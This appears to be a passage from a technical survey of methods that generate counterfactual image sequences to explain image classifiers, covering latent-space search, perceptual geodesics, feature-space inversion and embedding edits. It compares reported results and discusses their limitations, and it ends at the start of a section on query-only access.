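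Papers differ in their stopping rules. xGEMs and REVISE stop when the label flips. PLACE uses the loss $\max(0.55-p,0)$, where $p$ is the target class's probability. This loss is zero once $p$ reaches 0.55, so just past the boundary only the other loss terms still affect the image. The more common cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, never quite reaches zero, so its gradient continues to push $p$ upward. Dombrowski and colleagues continue until $p$ reaches 0.99 in most of their experiments.

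If the worked example's score were converted to a probability in the usual way, with $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, a search with a threshold of 0.99 would continue to $z\approx2.12$, about five times as far from the source as the crossing. The larger change may make the picture easier to read, but most of that change isn't needed to flip the classifier's answer.

Pegios and colleagues tested how running more steps affects results on census records. Plain latent descent had flipped 99% of the predictions after 50 steps and still 99% after 150, but the average total change to a record rose from 2.97 to 3.65. Another of their methods, which takes steps of fixed length, had flipped only 70% after 50 steps but 96% after 100. Comparing how much two methods change their inputs after the same number of steps can therefore favor the method that needs more steps to flip the predictions.

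### From a search to a displayed sequence

A search produces a list of codes, and there are several ways to turn it into the row of pictures that a reader sees.

The most direct way to present the path is to show the optimisation steps, as the xGEMs and REVISE papers do. REVISE numbers its frames by how many steps they come before or after the flip. The search visited each of these pictures, but they are unevenly spaced. In the worked example, the latent steps grow from 0.20 to 0.29 because the slope increases. The distances between successive pictures grow more, from 0.31 to 0.69, because the generator also stretches the curve.

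The choice of loss adds to this. When a search follows the probability itself, as in plain descent, the gradients are very small while the classifier is confident. In a two-class model with the probability formula above, the gradient with respect to the score is about 250 times larger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.001. With a constant step size, the path would begin with many nearly identical frames and then change suddenly near the boundary. Optimisers such as Adam, which most of these studies use, partly correct for this by rescaling the steps for each latent number, but they also carry momentum from earlier steps, which makes the path uneven in a different way. A viewer who sees a sudden change between frames 11 and 12 therefore can't tell whether the classifier is sensitive there or the optimiser took a long step.

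A second way keeps only the two ends of the search and walks a straight line between them:

$$z(t)=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z',\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

Equal steps in $t$ are equal steps in the latent space, and the rule is the same for every classifier, which makes sequences easier to compare. However, the intermediate images are generated without using the classifier's gradient, so the line may cross the boundary at a different point from the search or pass through a third class. When Zaher and colleagues drew straight lines between a photograph and an unrelated picture of the target class, the middle frames contained ambiguous hybrids and warped textures. The end of a gradient search is usually much closer to its source, so this problem should be milder there, but that needs checking.

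Equal steps in latent space don't produce equal visual changes either. On the parabola between $z=0.5$ and $z=1.228$, the midpoint of the codes is $z=0.864$, but the image halfway along the curve has a code of about $0.92$.

The third way is to resample either kind of path. One generates many frames, measures the LPIPS distance between neighbours, adds up these distances along the path, and keeps frames at equal intervals of the total. Bisecting between the two frames where the label changes then adds detail around the crossing. If the label changes more than once, each change needs its own bisection. Every new frame has to go through the classifier, but the extra frames take little compute compared with the search because none requires a gradient. When the frames are evenly spaced by visual distance, a jump in the target class's probability is much better evidence that the classifier is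 sensitive to what changed there. The frames added around the crossing are closer together, so their captions should give their positions along the path.

Zaher and colleagues do something similar in their method, which optimises a whole path at once. They periodically shorten the path so that it ends at the target-class frame nearest the source, then insert midpoints between the remaining codes. They measure smoothness by the average LPIPS distance between neighbouring frames, which fell substantially as the number of points rose from three to ten and changed little after that. However, one large jump among many tiny steps may give the same average as steady progress. Reporting the largest step as well would reveal such a jump.

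However the frames are chosen, they show one of many possible paths. In a latent space of 512 dimensions, the boundary is typically a surface of 511 dimensions, and a search finds a single point on it. The path also depends on the coordinates used for the latent code. If the worked example used $w=z/2$ as its code, the generator could draw the same pictures, but the first step would cross the boundary, going from $z=0.5$ to $z=1.3$. With more than one latent number, a change of coordinates can alter the route as well as the spacing of the steps. Pegios and colleagues designed their alternative to plain descent partly to remove this dependence.

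Zaher and colleagues ran their method 15 times for each cat photograph, each time starting from a path to a different picture of a dog. The final counterfactual images varied much less than the routes to them, and were on average only about a fifth as far apart in LPIPS as two random dog pictures. Plain descent returns the same path every time it starts from the same code with the same settings, so testing its stability requires changing the starting code slightly, or changing the step size, and looking for image features that change along the path in every run.

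## How can the path avoid changes that fool the classifier without changing what people see?

A generator limits the search to changes it can produce, but StyleGAN2 can produce single hairs, fine skin texture and slight shifts in shade. If a classifier responds to these details but people don't, the search can still end at an adversarial example.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for such images on purpose. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image $\tilde x$ on the image manifold for which the classifier's top answer differs from the true class $y$, even though

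$$p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\quad\text{for every other class }y'$$

Here $p$ is the true data distribution, not the classifier's output. The condition is needed because a search over latent codes can turn a handwritten 5 into a genuine 6, and a classifier that labels it 6 is correct. To keep the true class the same, Stutz and colleagues trained one generator per class, so that the generator for 8s produces only 8s, and limited the change in each of the generator's ten latent numbers to at most 0.3.

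On-manifold adversarial examples exist for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The classifier misread an 8 that had lost its tail and a pullover that had lost its collar. People can see both changes but would still call the pictures an 8 and a pullover. The misread 8 shows that the classifier's answer depends on the tail. In ordinary adversarial examples, the changes looked like random noise and left the manifold at nearly a right angle. For computer-made letters, where the true generating process was known, the image on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original.

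*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested attacks on the pixels and on the latent code in a synthetic task with the classes "intersecting" and "non-intersecting". Pixel attacks worked for almost any image. Latent attacks had only limited success, and the images whose classification they did change look ambiguous to people.

StyleGAN2 leaves much more room for hidden patterns than a latent space of ten numbers does. Zaher and colleagues ran REVISE and plain descent with StyleGAN2, and judged every REVISE result in their main picture comparison to be adversarial. Plain descent also strayed out of the realistic region. The animal's eyes were misaligned in one result, the face was stretched in another, and a leaf had grown a spike.

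### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name". To separate useful counterfactuals from useless ones, they relied on a distance that favours few changes and required each counterfactual to describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both proposals. Single-pixel attacks are sparse and visible but explain nothing. Against the possible-worlds proposal, they note that people have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier. They accept that searching for counterfactual explanations is formally the same as searching for adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, partly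 support this by giving conditions under which methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the numbers mean to people. "Your income was £30,000" makes sense as part of an explanation, but the redness of one pixel does not. They conclude that counterfactuals for image classifiers will need to use meaningful internal features, such as a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps. They warn that such units are hard to find, because some hidden units respond to cats, foxes and cars alike.

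Timo Freiesleben argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some 9 is the closest image to a given 3 that gets a different answer. He argues that whether the inputs are meaningful can't separate the two. In one of his examples, a loan applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Every entry on the form has a plain meaning, but the change still fools the classifier. He adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual must be the closest input that gets a different answer, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

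This clarifies the definitions but doesn't help a search much. An image of a cat with an invisible change that makes the classifier label it "dog" can be both the closest counterfactual and an adversarial example. To reject it, the search would need the true class of every image it generates.

Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that possible worlds don't separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, since on-manifold adversarial examples exist. But they disagree about distance, and argue that the same optimisation produces meaningful counterfactuals when it uses a suitable distance measure and proper guidance. Freiesleben had already given a reason to doubt this. Many adversarial images look almost identical to their source, so a distance that matches human perception should rate them as very close, and the search will still find them. He suspects the deeper cause is that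 the classifier has not learned the robust concepts that people use.

### Measuring distance in the latent space

The latent space distorts distances, so equal latent steps change the picture by unequal amounts. Similarly, a centimetre on a common kind of world map covers much less ground near the pole than at the equator.

The generator's Jacobian $J$ gives the local scale of this map. A small step $v$ in the code changes the picture by about $Jv$, so the squared size of the change is $v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv$. This treats all pixel changes alike. A matrix $M$ can give more weight to the changes that matter, and the squared size becomes

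$$v^{\top}\,(J^{\top}MJ)\,v$$

The matrix $J^{\top}MJ$ is called the pullback metric, because it carries a way of measuring pictures back to the codes.

For the parabola $G(z)=(z,z^2)$ without $M$, $J^{\top}J=1+4z^2$, so a small step at $z=2$ changes the picture $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$ times as much as the same step at $z=0$. If people hardly noticed the second pixel, $M$ could give it a weight of 0.01. The metric would then be $1+0.04z^2$, and the two steps would count as almost equal.

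The length of a path is the sum of the sizes of its small steps. A geodesic is a shortest path under the chosen metric (strictly, one that no small detour can shorten). It may look curved in the latent space, just as the shortest flight between two cities looks curved on a flat map. Which path is shortest depends on $M$. If $M$ comes from pixel differences, the shortest path may fade one animal into another.

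### Correcting the gradient

Pegios and colleagues use the metric to correct each gradient step. Their update is

$$z'=z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},\qquad r=(J^{\top}MJ)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\ell$$

When $M$ weights all pixels equally, the picture changes in proportion to $J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the classifier's pixel gradient. This is the part of $g$ that the generator can produce, without the extra multipliers that plain descent applies. In the earlier example of hair and ears, the corrected step changes both equally.

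The full method also includes the generator's uncertainty. Pegios and colleagues use a VAE whose decoder gives a spread $\sigma$ as well as an average picture, and they make $\sigma$ small near the codes of the training data and large elsewhere. This adds the term $J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma$ to the metric, so any step towards a region without data counts as very long. On the curved sheet with a hole, where plain descent had crossed the hole, this term lengthened paths across it, and the corrected paths stayed near the data.

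A second version takes $M$ from the last hidden layer of the classifier being examined. On the census records, both versions had flipped 97% of the predictions after 150 steps, with an average total change of 1.80 and 1.83 per record. Plain descent flipped slightly more predictions but changed the records about twice as much.

Pegios and colleagues did not test the correction on images, where it may have a drawback. Plain descent weakens any pattern that the generator draws only faintly, including faint textures that could fool the classifier, and the corrected step restores these patterns to full strength. Zaher and colleagues adapted both versions to StyleGAN2 and report that many of the results were on-manifold adversarial examples. However, their adaptation leaves out the uncertainty term, so it does not fully test the original method.

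### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues' method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), optimises the whole path at once. It measures distance with an adversarially robust network, which has been trained on images altered to fool it. This training keeps the network's outputs steady under small perturbations, and earlier research found that the features of robust networks match human judgements of similarity better than the features of ordinary networks do. The default is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, separate from the classifier being examined.

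Let $h_k(x)$ be the robust network's activations at layer $k$ and $w_k$ a weight that stops large layers from dominating. For a path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, PCG minimises the energy

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\rVert^2$$

Because the step lengths are squared, uneven steps raise the energy. Two steps of size 5 give 25 + 25 = 50, while steps of 9 and 1 cover the same distance but give 81 + 1 = 82. The path with the lowest energy is therefore short and evenly spaced, and it approximates a geodesic. The search doesn't need to compute or invert the metric, because differentiating $E$ brings in the Jacobians automatically.

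For a cat that should become a dog, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the cat as $z_0$ and a picture of some dog as $z_T$, and place the other codes on a straight line between them. The standard path has $T=10$.
2. Hold both ends still and reduce $E$ for 200 steps. The straight line bends into a smooth path from this cat to this dog.
3. Release the dog's end and reduce $E+\lambda\,\ell(f(G(z_T)),y')$ for another 300 steps. The energy pulls the endpoint towards the cat, and the classifier's loss keeps it in the class "dog". The weight $\lambda$ rises on the same schedule as in their runs of REVISE, from 0.0001 to about 0.31.
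4. Every 50 steps, shorten the path to end at the picture closest to the cat among those that the classifier calls a dog, and fill in midpoints. Zaher and colleagues call this re-anchoring.

REVISE starts at the source image and moves away from it until the label flips, so it stops at the first weakness in the classifier that it reaches. PCG starts from a real image of a dog and moves towards the cat image.

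This difference in direction may matter more than the distance does. Zaher and colleagues write that their metric gives adversarial directions a large distance, but the formula for $E$ suggests the opposite. $E$ depends on how much the robust network's activations change, and robust training makes a network respond only weakly to faint patterns. A cat image with such a pattern added should therefore count as very close to the original, as Freiesleben's objection predicts. The distance does increase with visible changes, so it favours a path without needless ones.

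One of their tests fits this reading. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.0001, so that the energy dominated, only 37% of endpoints stayed in the target class. The images used for comparison were all still classified as the target class, but their average LPIPS from the source was 0.05, less than the 0.085 that PTI left between photographs of faces and their reconstructions. A change that small seems unlikely to turn a cat into a recognisable dog. With the normal schedule for $\lambda$, 95% stayed in the target class and the LPIPS was 0.21. So the distance seems to depend on the guidance, which consists of the start in the target class and a classifier loss that grows before the endpoint gets too close to the source.

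### Results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues compared five methods on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces, using the same StyleGAN2 and encoder for each. Robust FID replaces the network behind ordinary FID with an adversarially trained one, which faint patterns should affect less. The semantic margin uses a robust network that played no part in the search. It is the average distance from a counterfactual image to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class, minus the average distance to the 16 nearest inside it. A positive margin means that the image is closer to its nearest neighbors in the target class than to those outside it.

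| Method | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS from source | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain descent | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Corrected gradient, pixel distance | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Corrected gradient, classifier's features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE has the highest flip rate but the worst robust FID, and its images are on average closer to real animals outside the target class than to those inside it. The flip rate doesn't detect this because it is measured only with the classifier that the search optimised against. That classifier's prediction changes both when the picture now shows a dog and when it shows a cat with a misleading texture, so a method can have a high flip rate and still produce useless explanations.

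The flip rates also measure different things. The other four methods start in the source class and have to reach the target class. PCG's endpoint starts in the target class, so its 95% is the share of endpoints that stayed there while moving towards the source. A method that returned the picture of the dog unchanged would score 100%.

The two FID columns are computed with different networks, so scores are comparable only within a column. REVISE's score is 2.2 times PCG's on ordinary FID and 5.5 times on robust FID. PCG might have an advantage on the robust measures because the distance it uses also comes from adversarial training, but it also scores better on ordinary FID and LPIPS.

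REVISE's LPIPS of 0.85 is puzzling, because a change that people can't see should normally give a low value. Either many of its images were visibly damaged, or the network behind LPIPS reacts to the same faint patterns as the classifier. PCG's margin is 0.74 in the main comparison but 0.42 in a later test of what appears to be the same configuration, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact gaps. Zaher and colleagues collected no human judgements, so the evidence about what people would see comes from networks and the example pictures.

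The comparison doesn't show which part of PCG accounts for its better results, because none of the other methods uses robust features or starts from a target-class example. Running PCG with an ordinary network's features, or REVISE from a target-class example, would help separate the two effects.

Another experiment supports Freiesleben's suspicion about the classifier. Zaher and colleagues ran plain descent on an animal classifier that they had fine-tuned from a robust network. Robust FID fell from 39.7 to 16.6, even though the search used no special distance. The pictures are better, but they explain a different classifier, which is also a problem with smoothed surrogates.

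### What the method costs

PCG took 3.4 minutes per image on one high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as plain descent. The corrected gradient took 5.7 minutes because it solves a system of equations at every step. Doubling PCG's path to 20 steps raised its time to 7.2 minutes.

Most of the compute goes to training the generator. Zaher and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 from scratch on the animal images and again on a set of plant leaves, which took about 140 GPU-hours each time. For human faces, they could use existing generators. The training time matters most to someone who wants to examine a single classifier on an unusual kind of image.

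PCG also needs an example of the target class that the generator can reproduce well. Such examples are easy to find for cats and dogs, and the final images depended little on which dog the search started from. For a rare disease, the encoder may reconstruct all the available examples badly. The example may also introduce features that aren't needed for the classification, such as a dog's collar, and minimizing the energy removes them only if they add enough to the robust distance.

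The results depend partly on the choice of robust network. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a robust vision transformer raised robust FID only from 7.1 to 8.3, and using only early layers raised it to 12.2 and 13.8 for the two networks. But both networks were trained on ImageNet, and Zaher and colleagues caution that the distance is most trustworthy when the robust network and the generator cover roughly the same kind of image. A network trained on everyday photographs might barely respond to a small shadow on an X-ray that matters to a doctor.

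Even a well-chosen robust network can hide a real property of the ordinary classifier. If that classifier calls a cat a dog because of a faint texture, an adversarial image can reveal this. PCG leads the search away from such images and towards changes in the ears and muzzle. Those changes also flip the classifier's answer, but they don't show the viewer that the texture alone would have been enough.

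## What is gained by searching in the classifier's own feature space?

The searches described so far treat the classifier as a function of pixels. One can instead search the classifier's internal representations of images and use the generator only to turn the results into images.

ResNet-50 reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, the activations of its penultimate layer. Let $r$ be this list, and let $R$, the classifier's feature space, be the space of all such lists. The last layer then gives each class $c$ a score, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the activations:

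$$o_c(r)=u_c\cdot r+b_c$$

A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Two classes are equally probable where their logits are equal, so the boundary between class $y$ and class $y'$ is flat in $R$. The shortest path across it follows the direction $u_{y'}-u_y$ from any starting point. In pixel space the same boundary can bend sharply, so a gradient computed at one image may be inaccurate a short distance away.

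The drawback is that people can't tell what an image looks like from a list of 2,048 activations. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes two early ways around this, both from 2016. Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted an image's pixels until its activations matched a given list, which was slow. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to produce the image in one pass. Wehrheim and colleagues instead link $R$ to the latent space of an existing generator.

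### A linear link between classifier and generator

They generate pictures from random codes with StyleGAN-XL, pass each picture through the classifier and record its activations. From these pairs of codes and activations, linear regression finds the matrix $A$ and the offset $a$ for which

$$\tilde w=A\,r+a$$

comes closest to the true W code $w$ in squared distance. The regression is cheap to fit.

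A linear map could plausibly work here. The classifier's last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange images so that flat boundaries can separate them. Directions in W tend to have consistent visible effects, so if the classifier's feature space and W both represent ear size as a direction, a linear map can take one direction to the other.

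Wehrheim and colleagues compared the two spaces on sets of five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. A clustering algorithm that uses no labels recovered the classes about equally well in W and in $R$, and pairs of pictures that were similar in one space tended to be similar in the other. Both tests mainly detect class structure, and two random ImageNet classes may differ as much as a fungus and a truck, so the results are little evidence of whether the spaces also agree on details such as the length of a snout. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) provides finer evidence by matching individual units in generators with units in classifiers based on their activations, without training a network to translate between them.

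The cycle test checks the link itself. The generator makes an image from a code $w$, the classifier computes the image's activations, the link predicts a code $\tilde w$ from them, and the generator makes a second image from $\tilde w$. On new images, the second image looked very much like the first, and the error in the code was significantly smaller than for randomly selected images. However, a link that recovered only the breed would also give a smaller error than random images of other breeds. A comparison with random images of the same breed would be stricter.

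Wehrheim and colleagues also tried two small neural networks in place of the regression. The networks did better than the regression only for DenseNet-201, which has the largest feature space of the four classifiers tested.

### From pug and border collie to chihuahua

To turn a pug into a chihuahua, the method adds a shift $\Delta r$ to the pug's activations and minimises

$$-\,o_{y'}(r+\Delta r)+0.6\,o_{y}(r+\Delta r)-10\cos\big(\tilde w(r),\,\tilde w(r+\Delta r)\big)$$

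The first term raises the chihuahua logit and the second lowers the pug logit. The third keeps the new latent code pointing in nearly the same direction as the old one, which is meant to preserve the individual dog. Gradient descent adjusts $\Delta r$ until the classifier labels the generated picture a chihuahua or 2,000 steps have passed.

Because the logits are weighted sums, the first two terms together push the search in the same direction, $u_{y'}-0.6\,u_y$, at every step. The search needs no derivatives through the generator or the classifier's earlier layers. But the formula doesn't penalize the size of $\Delta r$, so the search would never settle without the stopping rule, and little pulls it back from its random initial shift. This may be why Wehrheim and colleagues got varied counterfactual directions for the same picture from different random starts.

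The formula also allows activations that no image could produce. For example, ResNet-50's penultimate activations can't be negative, but $r+\Delta r$ can be. Classifying the generated picture partly guards against this, because the search succeeds only if an actual picture changes the classifier's answer.

The displayed frames come from equally spaced points between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$. Because the map to W is linear, the frames also lie at equal steps along a straight line in W. The search in $R$ therefore determines only the direction and length of that line, and the generator determines what the pictures along it look like.

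In a second sequence, from border collie to chihuahua, the probability also jumps between two similar frames, as it does in the pug sequence. In both sequences, pixel distance and LPIPS from the source image rise smoothly through the boundary, so neither can be used to locate it.

### Turning frames into 45 measurements

To follow individual features, Wehrheim and colleagues segmented the images, assigning each pixel to a part of the dog. They outlined the parts by hand in only five generated images per class, then trained a small network to predict the outlines from the generator's intermediate activations, which already contain information about where each part is.

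The program measures nine parts of the dog (nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail). For each part, it records area, luminance (brightness), entropy (how uneven the surface looks), and the elongation and angle of a fitted ellipse, which gives 45 numbers per frame. Most segmentation errors lie along the edges of the dog, and small or rare parts tend to have the least accurate outlines. An error that stays the same in every frame matters little, because the analysis uses only changes across frames.

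From pug to chihuahua, ear area grew continuously, while luminance levelled off after the boundary. From border collie to chihuahua, the luminance of the head, eyes and body rose around the boundary. In other sequences, some features changed drastically or showed a kink near the boundary.

The frames lie on a straight line in W and would look the same if the classifier's boundary crossed that line somewhere else. The levelling-off in brightness, like any bend in the curves, must therefore come from how the generator turns that line into images or from the segmentation. It doesn't show that the classifier had received all the brightness it needed. Rising brightness can still push the classifier over the boundary, but the ears were growing at the same time and could equally have caused the flip. Separating the two would require making the dog brighter without enlarging its ears.

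Wehrheim and colleagues come closer to such a test when they change one unit at a time, draw the new picture and classify it again. One unit strongly affected the classifier's answer for four of the five breeds they studied, and changing it altered visible features such as colour or snout length. The classification of border collies was robust to changes in any single unit. This test doesn't fully isolate individual features either, because many units affect several parts together, especially the snout, ears and head.

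The classifier-guided paths can also be compared with paths made without the classifier. Given the same random numbers but a different breed label, StyleGAN-XL generates a different dog in a similar pose, and a straight line in W connects the two. Wehrheim and colleagues report that more features change along these lines than along the classifier-guided paths. A feature that changes along both kinds of path may simply accompany any change of breed in this generator.

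### What a sudden jump in probability means

A large jump between two nearly identical frames might suggest that the classifier is unstable at the boundary. The softmax alone can produce the same pattern. With two classes, it is the probability formula from the earlier worked example, $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=o_{y'}-o_{y}$ is the margin between the logits. Along a straight line in $R$, the margin grows by the same amount at every step. Six evenly spaced frames might have these values:

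| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $m$ | −10 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each step adds the same amount to the margin, but more than three quarters of the rise in probability happens between frames 3 and 4. $R$ will jump like this for any classifier that has a linear last layer and is confident at both ends of the line.

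Classifying the generated frames again could give a different result, since their margins may not grow evenly. Plotting these margins would show how much of the jump comes from the softmax. If the margin also jumps between two frames, the classifier is responding strongly to something that changed between them, possibly a texture too faint for people to notice.

The link can also hide changes. It maps 2,048 activations to a W code of 512 numbers, so at least 1,536 independent directions in $R$ have no effect on the picture. Suppose one of them encodes whether the dog wears a collar, and the classifier associates collars with chihuahuas. Shifting the activations in that direction would raise the chihuahua probability computed directly from $r+\Delta r$, but it wouldn't add a collar to the redrawn picture, so the probability computed from that picture would stay the same. Wehrheim and colleagues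 define the boundary as the point in $R$ where the predicted class changes, but their stopping rule classifies the redrawn picture, whose class may change at a different point.

The opposite error is possible too. If large ears usually come with a pale coat in the generated pictures, and the activations encode only the ears, the regression will predict a paler coat whenever the ears grow. The viewer would then see a colour change that had no effect on the classifier.

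### Access and scope

The method requires the classifier's last-layer weights and its penultimate-layer activations for thousands of images. A service that returns only probabilities or labels provides neither, so the method is not strictly black-box. Surrogates fitted to latent codes and the classifier's outputs avoid this requirement.

The analyses also use only generated images and compare classes that share a general shape. Wehrheim and colleagues expect a link trained on more diverse classes would emphasise coarse differences over details such as ears. However, the generator and the classifier don't need identical training data. The method also found interpretable units in ResNet-50 classifiers of gender and ethnicity when the generator, a StyleGAN-XL, was trained on a different set of faces.

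The linear link does not yet work for vision transformers, which are classifiers that process an image as a grid of patches. Wehrheim and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' region-by-region representations, because a W code does not separate the regions of an image. *FeatInv* (2025) replaces the linear link with a diffusion model conditioned on the classifier's feature maps, which preserve position. This can capture more than a regression on one short list of activations, but it requires training a generative model to translate features into images.

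### Moving the embedding of a foundation model

Two methods from 2026 start from a foundation model, a large, reusable network trained on broad data, such as CLIP. The model represents each image as a vector called an embedding. Bender and Morik's disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) edits this embedding and keeps the source image's noise map.

The changes follow a dictionary, a set of directions in the embedding space. If people have labelled the training images for attributes such as blond hair, a standard formula finds directions that match the labels. Without labels, the method can use the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On synthetic pictures of a square, these directions separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed horizontal with vertical position.

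To explain a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear probe, a weighted sum $q\cdot z$ of the embedding $z$, that imitates the classifier's output. For each dictionary direction $v_k$, it then computes

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,(q\cdot z)}{q\cdot v_k}\,v_k$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $q$ gives $q\cdot z'=-\,q\cdot z$. The edit flips the sign of the probe's score, so a score of −2 becomes +2, and it moves the embedding across the boundary along only one direction. The formula gives the new embedding in one step, without a search.

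Suppose the probe's score for "blond" is $2h+0.5m$, where $h$ stands for hair colour and $m$ for make-up. A portrait with $h=-1$ and $m=0$ scores −2. To raise the score to 2, the formula moves $h$ from −1 to 1 along the hair direction, but along the make-up direction it has to move $m$ from 0 to 8, and perhaps no real face has a value near 8. Bender and Morik acknowledge that some reflections leave the region that the decoder can draw well.

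In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) replace the reflection with a limit taken from data. They record the lowest and highest values of each component in a set of validation images, and move the component to whichever of the two brings the score closer to the boundary. If make-up ranged from −2 to 2 in the example, the edit would stop at $m=2$ with a score of −1, and the probe's answer would not flip. The limits apply to each component separately, so the resulting combination can still be unrealistic.

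Decoding several step sizes gives a sequence of images rather than a single counterfactual. On faces, Bender and colleagues found that small fixed steps, up to the point where the component reaches zero, barely changed the picture. Steps at least five times that long produced unrealistic images. The range-based limit avoided both problems.

The decoder and the dictionary need training only once for each kind of image, and public versions of both already exist for everyday photographs. Each new classifier needs only a new probe, which takes seconds to fit, and a classifier that is itself a linear probe on the same embedding doesn't need one. Each source image is inverted once, and that inversion is reused for every direction. Each counterfactual then takes one decoding run.

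### Speed and results

On one high-end graphics processor, the January version produced about 64 counterfactuals per second for the synthetic squares and 12 for faces. Gradient-based diffusion methods such as SCE produced about 0.01 or 0.02 per second. The October paper tests the newer version on squares, faces and tissue images, with classifiers trained on deliberately misleading data. For example, sex and hair colour went together in 98% of the training faces, so the "blond" classifier learned to use both.

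The table compares the October version with SCE, the strongest gradient-based method in that study. A flip counts as transferable if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changes its prediction, a test meant to exclude most adversarial examples. Gain is the share of the missing accuracy that the classifier recovers when it is retrained with selected counterfactuals added to the training data. A teacher, here usually a second classifier trained on data without the misleading pattern, selects the counterfactuals in which only the misleading feature changed. Each one keeps the label of its original image.

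| Images | Transferable flips, DiDAE / SCE | Gain, DiDAE / SCE | Counterfactuals per second, DiDAE / SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 82% / 92% | 77% / 91% | 48 / 0.02 |
| Faces | 59% / 97% | 36% / 23% | 14 / 0.02 |
| Tissue | 58% / 43% | 35% / 22% | 0.35 / 0.02 |

DiDAE's speed advantage is much larger on small images than on tissue, where it was 17 times as fast as SCE but slightly slower than FastDiME. On tissue, DiDAE's gain varied by about ten points between runs, and SCE was run only once on faces and once on tissue, so the difference in gain there is uncertain.

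DiDAE has a low flip rate on faces partly because it changes one attribute at a time. The classifier relies on both hair colour and sex, so after an edit to the hair, the unchanged sex still supports the original answer, and the answer flips about half the time. An edit that changed both would flip the answer more reliably but would not show how much each attribute matters.

SCE's 97% warrants caution for a different reason. Its face pictures often contained masks and unnatural textures, and a pattern that fools two classifiers trained on similar data still counts as a transferable flip. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to gain, which is less vulnerable to this problem. But gain measures how useful the pictures are for retraining, and people might still find them hard to understand.

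It is also unclear how much the range-based limit improved the method. DiDAE's transferable flips on squares rose from about 18% in January to 82% in October, but SCE's rose from 36% to 92% on the same kind of images, so the test probably became easier. The October version also uses a more accurate inversion.

### When an embedding predicts a flip that the picture does not produce

DiDAE searches in CLIP's feature space instead of the classifier's own, unless the classifier is itself a probe on CLIP. This requires less access to the classifier, because its scores for a set of images are enough to fit a probe that imitates it. But the probe may imitate the classifier badly, and the decoder may fail to produce the intended change.

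One comparison suggests that searching in the classifier's own space helps. In a single run on faces, the gain was 71% for a classifier built directly on the CLIP embedding and 33% for a separate ResNet-18. On squares, the figures were 85% and 79%. The two classifiers also differ in other ways, so the space may not explain the whole difference.

However, classifiers that share an embedding can still have different boundaries. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) retrained the final classifying layer several times on the same frozen embeddings. For MNIST digits embedded by a vision transformer, accuracy varied by at most 0.01 between the retrained layers, but the counterfactual success rate varied by up to 0.22. A probe with almost the same accuracy as the classifier can therefore still approximate its boundary poorly.

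Bender and colleagues measured how many predicted flips still occur after decoding. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboat pictures with a water jet and lifeboat pictures without one. The dictionary was a sparse autoencoder, which describes each embedding with a few active components out of 6,144. The probe predicted 444 flips for the water-jet component. After decoding, 109 pictures flipped the real classifier's decision, and in 92 of those a second encoding confirmed that the component had moved as intended. Another component, which an automatic labelling tool named "hertfordshire", would have ranked second based on the embedding alone, with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 passed both checks.

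A confirmed flip doesn't guarantee that the change is small or easy to interpret. On ImageNet photographs, many edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding or removing one object. Bender and colleagues suspect that such photographs form separate clusters, and that a straight move in the embedding can force the decoder to jump from one cluster to another. They haven't tested this.

*SCALE* (2026), a method for cancer tissue, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the ten image tiles that activate a component most strongly. It then averages their complete codes and moves the source towards that average, because the appearance of tissue may depend on several components together. This should make the target more realistic than pushing a single component to its limit would, but it also makes it harder to tell which changes affected the classifier.

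## How is the path found when only the classifier's outputs can be queried?

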